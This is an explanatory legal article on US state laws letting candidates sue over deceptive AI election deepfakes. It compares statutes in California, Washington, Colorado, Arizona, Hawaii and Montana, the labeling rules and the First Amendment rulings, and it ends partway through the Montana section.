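# Candidates' right to sue over deceptive election deepfakes

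## What is a candidate's right to sue over a deepfake, and how did it begin?

Election deepfakes are realistic audio recordings, images or videos of a candidate that someone has fabricated or altered to influence an election. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that about 31 US states regulate them, and at least 28 of those require a disclosure on AI-generated content. Some states also give the candidate a private right of action, meaning that the statute lets the candidate sue a violator without waiting for a prosecutor or an agency. The candidate can ask for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something, here usually to stop distributing the fake) and, in some states, for money. California gave candidates this right in 2019 with AB 730, and Washington did so in 2023 with SB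 5152.

A 2026 attack ad from Kentucky is a typical election deepfake. Around the start of April, about six weeks before a Republican congressional primary, a group called Kentucky 4th PAC ran the ad against Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL. One AI-generated clip showed him fleeing a Trump rally, and another showed him running from a battlefield while Donald Trump shot at unseen enemies. The ad had no apparent notice that AI had produced the footage, according to WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026). Kentucky's law on such ads has no criminal penalty for making or running one, but a spokesperson for the state attorney general told the station that campaigns could file a civil complaint in their circuit court if they thought an ad broke the law. The relevant section, the Kentucky Legislature's *Action against use of synthetic media in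 electioneering communication*, lets a candidate ask a judge to make the sponsor add a clear and conspicuous disclosure.

Elsewhere the candidate has to persuade an official to act. Texas made election deepfake videos a crime in 2019. When the lieutenant governor's campaign ran AI-generated ads in 2026 showing the Democratic challenger, Vikki Goodwin, in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas", she filed a criminal complaint. The campaign later removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video an obvious parody. In Oregon, OPB (2026) reported, state investigators can take a violator to court, and a judge may impose a fine of up to $10,000. The fine does not compensate the candidate. In North Carolina, which has no law against AI in campaign ads, Walker found a legislative candidate relying on a cease-and-desist letter.

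A private right of action lets a candidate decide whether and when to sue over a deepfake, and ask the court for an order aimed at the ad itself. The candidate also has to hire lawyers and prove the case.

### Defamation, the older remedy

Candidates could sue over false campaign material long before deepfake laws existed. Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a person's reputation, such as a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. But candidates are public figures, and since *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) the First Amendment has required public figures to prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of spite. The candidate must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a standard above "more likely than not" and below "beyond reasonable doubt".

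Someone who fabricates a video knows the scene never happened, so actual malice should be easier to show against the maker of a deepfake than against a newspaper that misread a document. It is harder to show against a supporter who shared the clip in good faith.

Time is the bigger problem. Roy Moore, a former chief justice of Alabama, ran for the US Senate in 2017 and later sued the Senate Majority PAC over an ad that drew on news reports of sexual misconduct. The ad was not a deepfake, but the suit shows how long such a case can take. A jury awarded Moore $8.2 million in 2022. In April 2026 a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because Moore had not proved actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roy Moore’s $8 Million Defamation Award Reversed on Appeal* (2026). The PAC's lawyers said the litigation had lasted seven years in Elias Law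 Group's *Eleventh Circuit Unanimously Reverses Verdict Against Senate Majority PAC*. In July 2026, more than eight years after the election, Wittenbrink (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take Moore's case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

Some candidates sue too late for any court to help before the vote. The day before the 2024 election, John Lee, a Republican running for Congress in Nevada, filed a defamation suit over audio he called a deepfake, according to 404 Media's *GOP Candidate Claims Incest Arrangement Audio Is a ‘Deepfake’*.

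Defamation law also doesn't cover every harmful fake. A fake in which a candidate endorses a tax increase may lose the candidate votes without damaging their reputation in the legal sense. Green (2019), in *Counterfeit Campaign Speech*, argued that such fakes differ in kind from ordinary campaign lies, which are claims about a candidate that voters can weigh. Green classed putting false words in a candidate's own mouth as a form of fraud.

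Opponents of new legislation did not accept that existing law had a gap. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* quotes a representative of the California News Publishers Association who called deepfakes "an old problem of disinformation dressed up in new clothes" and recommended more speech as the remedy.

### What California replaced in 2019

California already had a law on doctored campaign pictures, the Truth in Political Advertising Act of 1998. A brochure from an Illinois legislative race the year before prompted the law. In the brochure, a candidate had pasted his own face over someone else's to make it look as if he had been at a bill signing. The Act barred anyone from producing or distributing, with actual malice, campaign material that superimposed a candidate's image into a picture or another person's image into a picture of a candidate. A sponsor could avoid the ban by printing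 "This picture is not an accurate representation of fact" next to the picture. Any registered voter could ask a court for an injunction. The candidate in the picture could also sue for damages equal to the cost of producing and distributing the material, plus legal fees.

The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019) pointed out that the legislature had not updated the Act for newer techniques in more than twenty years. In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, altered to make her appear drunk, spread online. People watched it more than three million times, according to Courthouse News' *California Gov. Newsom Signs Deepfake Bill Into Law*. Facebook refused to take it down. CBS News' *Newsom Signs Bill Banning 'Deep Fakes' Within 60 Days Of Elections* traced the bill to that video. Marc Berman, a Democratic assemblymember from Palo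 Alto, authored AB 730. He used a bill that the Assembly had already passed, on the confidentiality of voter pre-registration records, and the Senate replaced its text with the deepfake provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 730 on October 3, 2019.

The Pelosi clip was footage that someone had slowed down, not a deepfake in the strict sense. Berman told the San Francisco Chronicle (2019) that the law would also cover crude edits like this, and the statute's definition does not mention artificial intelligence.

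### What a candidate has to prove

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) rewrote section 20010 of the state's Elections Code. It prohibits a person, committee or other entity from distributing "materially deceptive audio or visual media" of a candidate within 60 days of an election in which the candidate is on the ballot, if the distributor acts with actual malice and with a particular intent. Each of these conditions narrows the right to sue.

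The 60-day window excludes anything that circulates only earlier in the campaign. In August 2026, for example, Wisconsin congressman Derrick Van Orden posted an AI-generated video of an opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promising to exploit corruption. Under a rule like California's, an August post would fall outside the window for a November election, unless a court treated leaving it online as continued distribution.

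The media must be an image or recording of the candidate's appearance, speech or conduct that someone has intentionally manipulated. A reasonable person would also have to mistake it for authentic and come away with a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the one the unaltered original would have given. Trimming a pause or brightening a photograph would therefore not be enough.

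That comparison works well for an edited clip like Pelosi's, but less well for a video generated entirely by software, because there is no original. The Assembly committee plainly meant the bill to cover deepfakes, but the definition does not specify what a judge should use as the original in that case.

The authenticity test can be the harder one for a plaintiff to meet. If the Gallrein ad had run in California, the defense would surely have argued that nobody could mistake it for real footage. A retired colonel who defended Gallrein had called it a "Disneyland AI cartoon", which would have supported that argument.

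Actual malice is a standard from defamation law, though the new section does not define it. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, made this connection his main argument in a letter supporting an earlier version of the bill. He wrote that the First Amendment does not protect defamation of public figures when the speaker knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is, and that AB 730 "uses exactly this legal standard".

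The distributor must also intend either to harm the candidate's reputation or to trick someone into voting for or against the candidate. Including votes "for" the candidate extends the law to flattering fakes, which defamation law does not cover. But only a candidate whose own voice or likeness appears in the media may sue. If a candidate faked a flattering picture of himself, as in the Illinois brochure, his opponent would have no claim under section 20010. The 1998 Act would have let any registered voter sue over it.

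### The label and the exemptions

Under a rule known as a safe harbor, a distributor who labels the media in the required form is not liable, no matter how deceptive the content is. The label must read "This _____ has been manipulated", with "image", "video" or "audio" in the blank. On visual media, the text must be easy to read and at least as large as any other text, and in a video it must stay on screen throughout. For audio, a speaker must read the label clearly at the beginning, at the end, and at least every two minutes in between.

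These terms are hard for an advertiser to meet. In the same Kentucky primary, another group ran a fake video of Gallrein's rival, Thomas Massie, checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. Such notices are often in small print, and this ad had a line in white letters at the bottom that read, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence." Massie still feared that older voters would believe the footage. He lost the primary on May 19, though Salon (2026) left open what part the ad played. In California, that line would not have matched the required wording, and the sponsor would have had to argue that the ad really was satire.

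Satire and parody are exempt from section 20010 even without a label. The other exemptions protect those who carry or report on a fake:

- broadcasters that show it in a genuine news program and make clear that its authenticity is in doubt;
- broadcasters that someone has paid to air it;
- news websites, newspapers and magazines that state clearly that it does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did.

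The section also leaves Section 230 intact, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In practice, a candidate sues the campaign, committee or individual behind the fake, not the television station or social network that carried it. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California considered this a basic weakness, arguing that the bill was least likely to apply where voters were most likely to encounter a deepfake.

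### What a court can order

A candidate can seek an injunction or other equitable relief to stop the distribution of a deceptive deepfake. Courts must give these cases priority on their calendars, as they do disputes over voter registration and contested elections. The chance to stop a deepfake quickly is the main advance over an ordinary defamation suit, where the usual remedy is money after a trial.

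However, giving these cases precedence does not set a deadline for deciding them. The news publishers argued in 2019 that nothing in the bill guaranteed a ruling before election day, and that damages after the vote do not make an election any fairer. The ACLU's coalition warned that if courts cannot decide in time, a politician could sue over a genuine recording and use the pending case to persuade voters that it was fake. The bill's only safeguard against this is the general risk of losing and paying the other side's costs.

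The candidate can also sue the distributor for general or special damages. General damages cover harm without an exact price, such as a lost reputation, and special damages cover itemized financial loss. The section sets no minimum or maximum. A candidate may still pursue any other remedy, including a defamation claim.

In every such case, the candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The court may award reasonable legal fees and costs to "a prevailing party", which means either side. A candidate who wins may recover the cost of suing, but one who sues over something that turns out to be parody may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

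### Expiry dates

AB 730 was a temporary law, set to lapse on January 1, 2023. In 2022 the California Legislature moved the date to January 1, 2027 with AB 972. A second extension, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), also by Berman, keeps section 20010 in force until January 1, 2031. Newsom signed it on September 19, 2026. The prohibition, the label and the remedies are the same as in 2019.

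In 2019, the ACLU of California, the news publishers, the cable industry and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all objected to versions of the bill. For the June 2026 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 686* (2026), recorded no opposition and no letters of support. The committee mentioned a federal ruling against AB 2839, a broader California deepfake law from 2024, but saw no reason to think that section 20010 was also at risk.

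If the legislature does not act before 2031, the 1998 rule on superimposed pictures returns. Voters would regain the right to seek an injunction, and depicted candidates would again sue for the cost of the material. Section 20010 would no longer cover audio, and suits under it would lose their priority on the court calendar.

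## How do the states differ in who can sue, over what and for what?

Most of the 31 or so state laws on election deepfakes date from 2024 or later. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on October 21, 2026, lists enacted laws in 33 states, but Massachusetts's law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's. That leaves the 31 that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted in June 2026. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain fakes even with a disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026).

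It is harder to say how many of these states let candidates sue. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says "most states" do but gives no number. The count also depends on what qualifies as a right to sue over a deepfake. A Kentucky candidate can ask a judge to order a disclosure, and an Arizona candidate can usually get only a declaration that the media is fake. In Montana and Virginia, according to the same alert, a candidate could sue over unauthorized use of their likeness, much as a company sues over its trademark.

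### Washington: paid ads and their sponsors

Washington's SB 5152 uses the same label and much of the same definition as California's AB 730, but it covers far fewer fakes. Since January 1, 2026, the candidate's right to sue has been in section 29B.35.010 of Washington's code.

Washington State Legislature's *Action by candidate for relief and damages* defines "synthetic media" as an image, audio recording or video that someone has intentionally manipulated to create a realistic but false result. The manipulation may involve generative adversarial networks, an AI technique for producing lifelike images, or any "other digital technology". The result must appear to a reasonable person to show a real individual doing or saying something that never happened. As in California, it must also leave a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original, which raises the same difficulty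 when no original exists.

The candidate can sue only if the fake appears in an "electioneering communication". Under Washington State Legislature's *Electioneering communication*, this means a broadcast, digital message, mailing, billboard or similar item that:

- clearly identifies a candidate for state, local or judicial office;
- appears within 60 days before an election for that office;
- has a market value or cost of at least $1,000, alone or together with the same sponsor's other communications about the candidate in that period.

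A candidate for Congress therefore has no claim under this law. The statute still sets the spending threshold at $1,000, but the Washington Public Disclosure Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, gives it as $2,000 because a rule doubled the reporting threshold. If a sponsor spent $1,500 on a deepfake, a judge would have to decide which figure governs the candidate's suit.

One exclusion in the definition, for "an expenditure by" the authorized committee of a state, local or judicial candidate, could matter more than the threshold. Read literally, it would exempt a deepfake ad that the opponent's own campaign paid for, so the law would mainly cover outside groups.

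Where the law does apply, the candidate has less to prove than in California. The section does not mention any intent to deceive voters, and it does not require actual malice for either an injunction or damages. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1442* (2023), the companion bill in the other chamber, required actual malice for an injunction but not for damages. Under the enacted law, the candidate must establish "the use of synthetic media" by clear and convincing evidence, while the label is an affirmative defense that the defendant has to raise and prove. In California, the candidate must establish the whole violation by clear and convincing evidence.

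The candidate can seek an injunction against publication and sue the sponsor (whoever paid for the ad) for general or special damages. As in California, the court may award legal fees to whichever side wins. House Bill 1442 would have given these cases precedence over others, but the enacted section only encourages courts to decide them "expediently".

Broadcasters, newspapers and online services that carry the ad are generally not liable. Under Washington State Legislature's *Liability of medium disseminating communication* (2023), a medium may be liable if it removes the sponsor's label or changes an ad so that it becomes synthetic media. Neither exception applies to a licensed broadcaster airing a candidate's ad under the federal equal-time law, which bars the station from censoring the message.

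In Washington, the candidate's suit is the only way to enforce the law. When the state's Public Disclosure Commission (2024) adopted rules on synthetic media, it said it would not investigate complaints about deepfakes.

### Colorado: a lawsuit alongside a complaint

Colorado lets a candidate use both routes. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) prohibits anyone from distributing a communication with an unlabeled deepfake of a candidate to voters in that race. The ban covers the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. It applies only if the distributor knows, or recklessly disregards, that the candidate never said or did what the deepfake shows. The law has no spending threshold and covers candidates for federal office as well as incumbents.

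Its definition of a deepfake is narrower than California's in one respect, because it covers only content that generative AI has substantially created or modified. The slowed-down Pelosi video would not count if the editor had used ordinary software.

The candidate can ask for an injunction, which the district court must hear "at the earliest practical time", and for compensatory damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Punitive damages punish the distributor rather than compensate for the candidate's loss, which matters when the candidate can't put a figure on the harm. Unlike the laws in California and Washington, the section does not offer legal fees to a defendant who wins.

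Anyone, including a voter, can separately file a complaint with the secretary of state. If a hearing officer finds a violation, the minimum penalty is 10 percent of the amount paid to promote the fake, or $100 if nobody paid to promote it. A candidate who cannot afford a lawsuit can still file a complaint, but the penalty does not compensate the candidate.

### California and Hawaii: plaintiffs who do not appear in the fake

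In 2024 California added a much broader right to sue with AB 2839, which created a separate section 20012 of the Elections Code. The enacted text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 20012* (2024), let any "recipient" of a prohibited fake, meaning anyone who saw or heard it, sue for an injunction or damages. Elections officials could also sue, as could candidates and committees taking part in the election.

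AB 2839's ban began 120 days before an election and covered unpaid posts as well as ads. The plaintiff had to show malice, defined much like actual malice, but not the further intent that AB 730 requires. Instead, the content had to be reasonably likely to harm "the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". The candidate harmed could be a rival of the person shown, so in a case like the Illinois brochure, the opponent could have sued under AB 2839 but not under AB 730.

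The rules on legal fees also favored plaintiffs. In an injunction suit, the court had to award fees to a winning plaintiff but not necessarily to a winning defendant. In a damages suit, whichever side won collected fees.

After a federal court ruled against AB 2839, the legislature rewrote the section. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) carries the new text, which took effect when Newsom signed it on September 19, 2026, in time for the November election. The window for fakes of candidates shrank from 120 days to 30. The test is now whether the content "would be material to a voter's electoral decisions", rather than whether it is likely to cause harm. Ordinary recipients lost the right to sue. Rival candidates, committees in the election and elections officials can still sue under the operative text, although the bill's official digest might suggest otherwise because it describes the depicted individual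 as taking the recipients' place.

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 also let people other than candidates sue, including anyone depicted in a deepfake and organizations representing voters. Such an organization could have sued when a candidate lacked the money or the time. The act had no exemption for satire, and a court overturned it for that reason, according to Wiley Rein's alert.

### Arizona and Maryland: little or no private remedy

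Arizona's HB 2394 offers the fastest ruling of these laws but the weakest remedy. For a candidate, the "sole remedy" is in practice declaratory relief, which means the court formally states that the media is a digital impersonation but does not order anyone to take it down.

Arizona State Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* lets a candidate or any other citizen of the state sue over a fake of themselves within two years of discovering it. The judge must rule on a request for a preliminary declaration within two days of receiving the papers, not counting weekends and court holidays. At that stage, the candidate needs clear and convincing evidence and must also show one of several further grounds, the simplest being that an election for the office will take place within 180 days. For a permanent declaration, the candidate only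 has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

Injunctions and damages are available only for sexual or nude fakes, and only to a plaintiff who "was not a public figure". Since candidates are almost always public figures, they could normally win only a declaration under this section, even over a pornographic deepfake. They can still bring other claims, such as defamation, but cannot rely on the judge's findings from the preliminary stage to support them.

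Wilson and Woynerowski, in *Don't California My Arizona*, recommend this design to other states because it limits claims to the person depicted and avoids damages awards that could discourage political speech. It would suit a candidate who mainly needs something official to show voters and reporters in the last week of a campaign, but it does little about a sponsor who is willing to keep running the ad. Arizona's separate disclosure law, SB 1359, sets penalties of $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, so a 30-day violation would cost $525.

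Maryland's SB 141, enacted in May 2026, gives candidates no right to sue. Only the state can enforce it, according to Wiley Rein's alert. But the law prohibits some fakes that would be allowed elsewhere if labeled.

### The suits side by side

The table compares the laws that let candidates sue. It omits Hawaii's law, which is no longer in force, and Maryland's, which does not allow private suits.

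| | California AB 730 | California AB 2839 (2024 text) | California AB 502 (2026) | Washington SB 5152 | Colorado HB24-1147 | Arizona HB 2394 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff** | Depicted candidate | Any recipient; candidates and committees in the election; elections officials | Depicted person; candidates and committees in the election; elections officials | Depicted candidate for state, local or judicial office | Depicted candidate or incumbent | Depicted candidate or citizen |
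| **Defendant** | Distributor | Distributor or republisher | Distributor or republisher | Sponsor | Distributor | Publisher; for paid ads, whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for the ad |
| **Time window** | 60 days | 120 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days (primary), 90 days (general) | None for the fake; election within 180 days is one ground for a fast ruling |
| **State of mind** | Actual malice, plus intent to injure the candidate or deceive a voter | Knowledge or recklessness | Knowledge or recklessness | None beyond intentional manipulation | Knowledge or recklessness | Fake made with intent to deceive |
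| **Remedies** | Injunction, damages | Injunction, damages | Injunction, damages | Injunction, damages | Injunction, compensatory and punitive damages | Declaration |
| **Effect of a label** | Full protection | Protects only self-portrayals and parody | Protects only self-portrayals and parody | Full defense | Full protection | No set wording; weighs against the claim |
| **Parody** | Exempt | Exempt only with a label | Exempt if a reasonable person would recognize it, or with a label | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |

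AB 502's time windows for candidates are unusually short. WashU Law's *Political Media* gives 60 to 120 days before an election as the typical range. State-of-mind rules also vary more than the table suggests. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a distributor in some states may be liable merely because they should have known the content was fake.

Washington has no parody exemption, but its law covers only "realistic" fakes, so an obvious cartoon would probably fall outside it. A convincing impression meant as a joke is more likely to be covered, and its sponsor would be wise to label it.

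### How big a label, and for how long?

Washington copies AB 730's rules on the size and duration of a label. The label must be at least as large as any other text in the ad, so a large headline requires an equally large label. This stops a sponsor from hiding the label in small print, but the label then takes up space the sponsor wanted for the message.

AB 502 replaces that comparison with fixed sizes for labels under section 20012. On a video, the letters must be in Arial Regular and at least 4 percent of the picture's height or width, whichever is less. On a standard 1,920-by-1,080 high-definition picture, that is about 43 pixels. Flyers need 14-point type and online graphics need 11-point type. On billboards and yard signs, the label must be at least 5 percent of the ad's height. The label's color must contrast with the background, and a video label must still last for the whole video.

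Under both versions of section 20012, the ordinary "manipulated" label protects candidates who fake footage of themselves, and a separate label protects parody. No label under that section protects someone who fakes a serious video of an opponent. The "manipulated" label would protect that person under AB 730, which remains in force, so advertisers in California have to check both laws.

Colorado compares text sizes in the same way as AB 730 but requires a longer statement. The label must explain that the media "has been edited" and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, must include the statement, the tool that produced the deepfake, and the date and time it was created. Where technically feasible, later users must not be able to remove the label easily. Wiley Rein's alert lists Washington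 as also requiring labels in metadata, but Washington's code section on candidates' suits contains no such condition.

The Colorado statute does not expressly require a video label to last for the whole video, but it requires compliance with any rules from the secretary of state and with any applicable federal broadcasting rules on size, duration and placement.

Washington also follows AB 730 on audio. Colorado differs only for recordings longer than two minutes, which must repeat the spoken label at least every minute instead of every two. A five-minute recording would need at least four readings between the opening and closing labels in Colorado and two in the other states.

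Arizona does not prescribe any wording for labels. The plaintiff must show either that the publisher failed to "reasonably convey" that the media was fake or disputed, or that the fakery would not have been obvious to a reasonable person. Because of the word "either", a plaintiff could argue that a very convincing video meets the second condition despite its label, though the better argument is that a prominent label makes the fakery obvious.

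### One fake under four laws

Suppose Dana Holt is running for state senate. Seventy-five days before the November general election, a neighbor posts a 30-second AI-generated video in which she admits to taking a bribe. He knows she never made the confession. He made the video with a free app, spends nothing to promote it and adds no label.

Under AB 730, Holt has no claim on the day he posts the video, because the 60-day window has not opened. She would have to wait two weeks for it to open and then argue that leaving the video online counts as distributing it.

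Under AB 2839 as enacted, she could sue at once because the post falls within 120 days, the neighbor knows it is false, and a fake confession to bribery is likely to harm her reputation. Any voter who watched it could also sue him. AB 502 has replaced that text, so nobody could sue under section 20012 yet.

In Washington the claim fails because the video appeared before the 60-day period began. It would probably fail even if the video had appeared during that period, since a free post made with a free app is unlikely to have a value or cost of $1,000.

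Colorado's 90-day window for a general election covers the post, and the law applies to unpaid individuals. Holt could seek an injunction and damages, including punitive damages, and anyone could file a complaint that would lead to a penalty of at least $100. In a primary, the window would be 60 days and Holt would have no claim.

Suppose an outside political committee pays $20,000 to run the same video as an ad, 40 days before the general election. A large caption reads "Holt took the money". A line of small print at the bottom, shown for three seconds, reads "This video has been manipulated."

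AB 730 now applies. The committee used the right words, but the label is smaller than the caption and is missing for 27 of the 30 seconds, so it gives no protection. Holt still has to prove that the committee acted with actual malice and intended to injure her or deceive a voter. The committee might cite the label as evidence of good faith, but that argument would be weak because most viewers would miss the label.

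AB 2839 would also have covered the ad, and even a perfect label would not have exempted it, because the committee is not portraying itself and the ad is not parody. Under AB 502, Holt could not sue on day 40, but she could sue ten days later if the ad was still running.

In Washington, the ad runs within 60 days of the election, and the spending is well above either version of the threshold. Holt can sue the committee without proving malice, and the committee's defense fails because the label is too small and isn't shown for long enough. The result could change if her opponent's campaign had paid for the ad, because the law has an exclusion for campaign committees. If Holt were running for Congress, she would have no claim under this law.

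In Colorado the label fails because it is too small and uses the wrong statement, and the committee would also need the required metadata. A complaint to the secretary of state could add a penalty of at least $2,000, or 10 percent of the spending. If the committee enlarged the label to match the caption but still showed it for only three seconds, it would remain liable in Washington and under AB 730. In Colorado, Holt would have to rely on the label's wording, the metadata or the additional rules, because the statute sets no minimum time on screen.

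## Does the right to sue survive the First Amendment?

Federal judges have ruled on free speech grounds against three state laws on election deepfakes: California's AB 2839, Hawaii's Act 191 and Montana's SB 25. None of the rulings covers AB 730 or Washington's SB 5152, which let only the depicted candidate sue. The judge in the California case suggested that a law limited to harmed candidates might be easier to defend. But a judge found Montana's law likely unconstitutional even though it had several of the same limits as AB 730.

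### Why AB 2839 failed

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", released a fake campaign ad, titled as a parody, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's post sharing it drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed AB 2839. Kohls sued the same day, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law on October 2. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and another creator of political humor later joined the case.

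Mendez gave his final ruling on August 29, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. The law applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and voting machines, and only to deceptive material. It discriminated by viewpoint, meaning it treated speech differently according to the side it took, because it covered fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one. It also let candidates publish labeled fakes of themselves, but Kohls could not have published a serious fake of a candidate even with a label.

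Because of this discrimination, AB 2839 had to pass strict scrutiny, which required California to show that the law was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The state accepted that test but argued that AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment allows.

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about receiving a military medal, that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. Defamation and fraud laws typically require actual harm as well as a falsehood, but AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects". Unlike fraud law, it also did not require that someone relied on the lie.

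The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief supporting California, compared AB 2839 to bans on impersonating government officials and on using people's likenesses without permission. This comparison fits deepfakes better than the one with fraud, since a deepfake uses a real person's face or voice. But EPIC conceded that the law covered more than those bans do.

For Mendez, the most significant difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was who could sue. Defamation law limits suits to the person harmed, while AB 2839 allowed anyone who received a fake to sue, even over a repost. He thought malicious lawsuits were a real risk and would discourage lawful speech.

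In 2024 Mendez also wrote that *New York Times v. Sullivan* protects even deliberate lies about the government. That does not settle whether candidates can sue over lies about themselves, because *Sullivan* allows such suits if the candidate proves actual malice.

California did persuade Mendez that it had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The legislature had cited robocalls made before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice like Joe Biden's told people not to vote. The state also submitted research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters and lead some to stay home.

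Kohls had brought a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid as written, not just as applied to him. California replied that a court should uphold the law if its valid uses outweighed its invalid ones. Mendez agreed that some uses would be valid, such as against a defamatory fake. But he held that these could not save a law that discriminates by viewpoint, because it does so every time it is used. On that reasoning, even a candidate with a strong defamation claim could not rely on AB 2839.

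### Can fact-checking keep up?

To pass strict scrutiny, California had to show that less restrictive measures would fail, not just that they would be harder to use. Mendez listed several: existing claims such as defamation, bans limited to lies about when and where to vote, public education, and fact-checking.

The experts disagreed most about fact-checking. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert, Ayers, answered that existing tools could work at scale, such as X's chatbot, Grok, and Community Notes, which lets X users write and rate corrections. Mendez concluded that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would not work.

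The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the same dispute. The plaintiffs' expert, Lucas, argued that written misinformation is also convincing and spreads quickly, and cited studies in which crowdsourced fact-checking reduced engagement with false posts. Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people to spot deepfakes would help. The state's expert mainly objected that education would take more resources than a ban, but the court did not accept this as a reason to restrict speech.

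None of this evidence shows that a correction can reach most voters when a fake appears two days before an election. The Hawaii court called counterspeech a viable alternative despite the conflicting testimony. In both cases, the state lost partly because it had the burden of proof. A state with good evidence about the last days of a campaign would have a stronger case.

Both courts also treated defamation suits as an alternative, but such suits are a poor option for a candidate who needs a ruling before the vote. Roy Moore, for example, spent seven years in litigation.

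### Labels on jokes

AB 2839 exempted parody only if it was labeled as manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". The label had to be at least as large as any other text. Mendez found that the label would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He treated the disclaimer as compelled speech, meaning words that the law forces a speaker to say.

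California compared the label to campaign finance disclosures, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison because a forced statement interferes with a comedian's creative work in a way that a financial disclosure does not.

The state also argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies, because nobody would take them for authentic recordings. But earlier in the case it had said that a voter might believe the Harris video was real, and at the 2025 hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez cited this uncertainty when he ruled that AB 2839 was also too vague. He found the term "electoral prospects" vague as well. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and put off others, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm the candidate's chances.

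Neither ruling rejected labels altogether. In 2024 Mendez wrote that a labeling rule could be constitutional if it was narrow enough. In 2025 California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez refused to keep the rest of the label rule because it would have required labels on parody but not on serious fakes. A rule that applied to all deceptive fakes would avoid that objection, though it would still compel speech.

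### Hawaii: depicted candidates could sue, and the law still fell

Mendez suggested that California could limit plaintiffs to "political candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech". Besides excluding other plaintiffs, this limit would require candidates to prove harm and would apply only to speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

Hawaii's Act 191 let fewer kinds of plaintiffs sue than AB 2839 did, but it did not meet those conditions. Depicted people, voters' organizations, and other candidates likely to be injured by the fake could seek an injunction. State officials could bring civil or criminal cases. The law applied from February of each election year until the general election and covered anyone who recklessly disregarded a risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted.

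The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about Hawaii politics, challenged the state's Act 191. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green, including one of Donald Trump endorsing him. On January 30, 2026, the court ruled that the law was invalid on its face. The law had other problems besides the missing exemption for satire. It didn't require actual harm, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person.

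The court found that Act 191 discriminated by content and speaker. It found no viewpoint discrimination in the text, because the law covered flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. But the court noted that no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them, so the law would probably favor one side in practice.

This is awkward for any law that relies on candidates to enforce it. Under AB 730, only the candidate shown in a flattering fake can sue over it, and that candidate has little reason to. Limiting who can sue therefore makes enforcement more one-sided. The best reply is that people also sue for defamation over lies that hurt them, and courts do not think this makes defamation law a form of viewpoint discrimination.

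### Montana: complaints over pride flags and a gas pump

Montana's law is closer to AB 730. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), known as SB 25, applies only to people "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor a deepfake within 60 days of the start of voting. It exempts parody, labeled or not, and any other deepfake that carries a label. A video's label needs to be only 4 percent of the picture's height.

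SB 25 lets a candidate, or the party representing the candidate, sue for an injunction and legal fees. The court must give the case priority if the harm is current or ongoing. A plaintiff who proves actual damages can recover them, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

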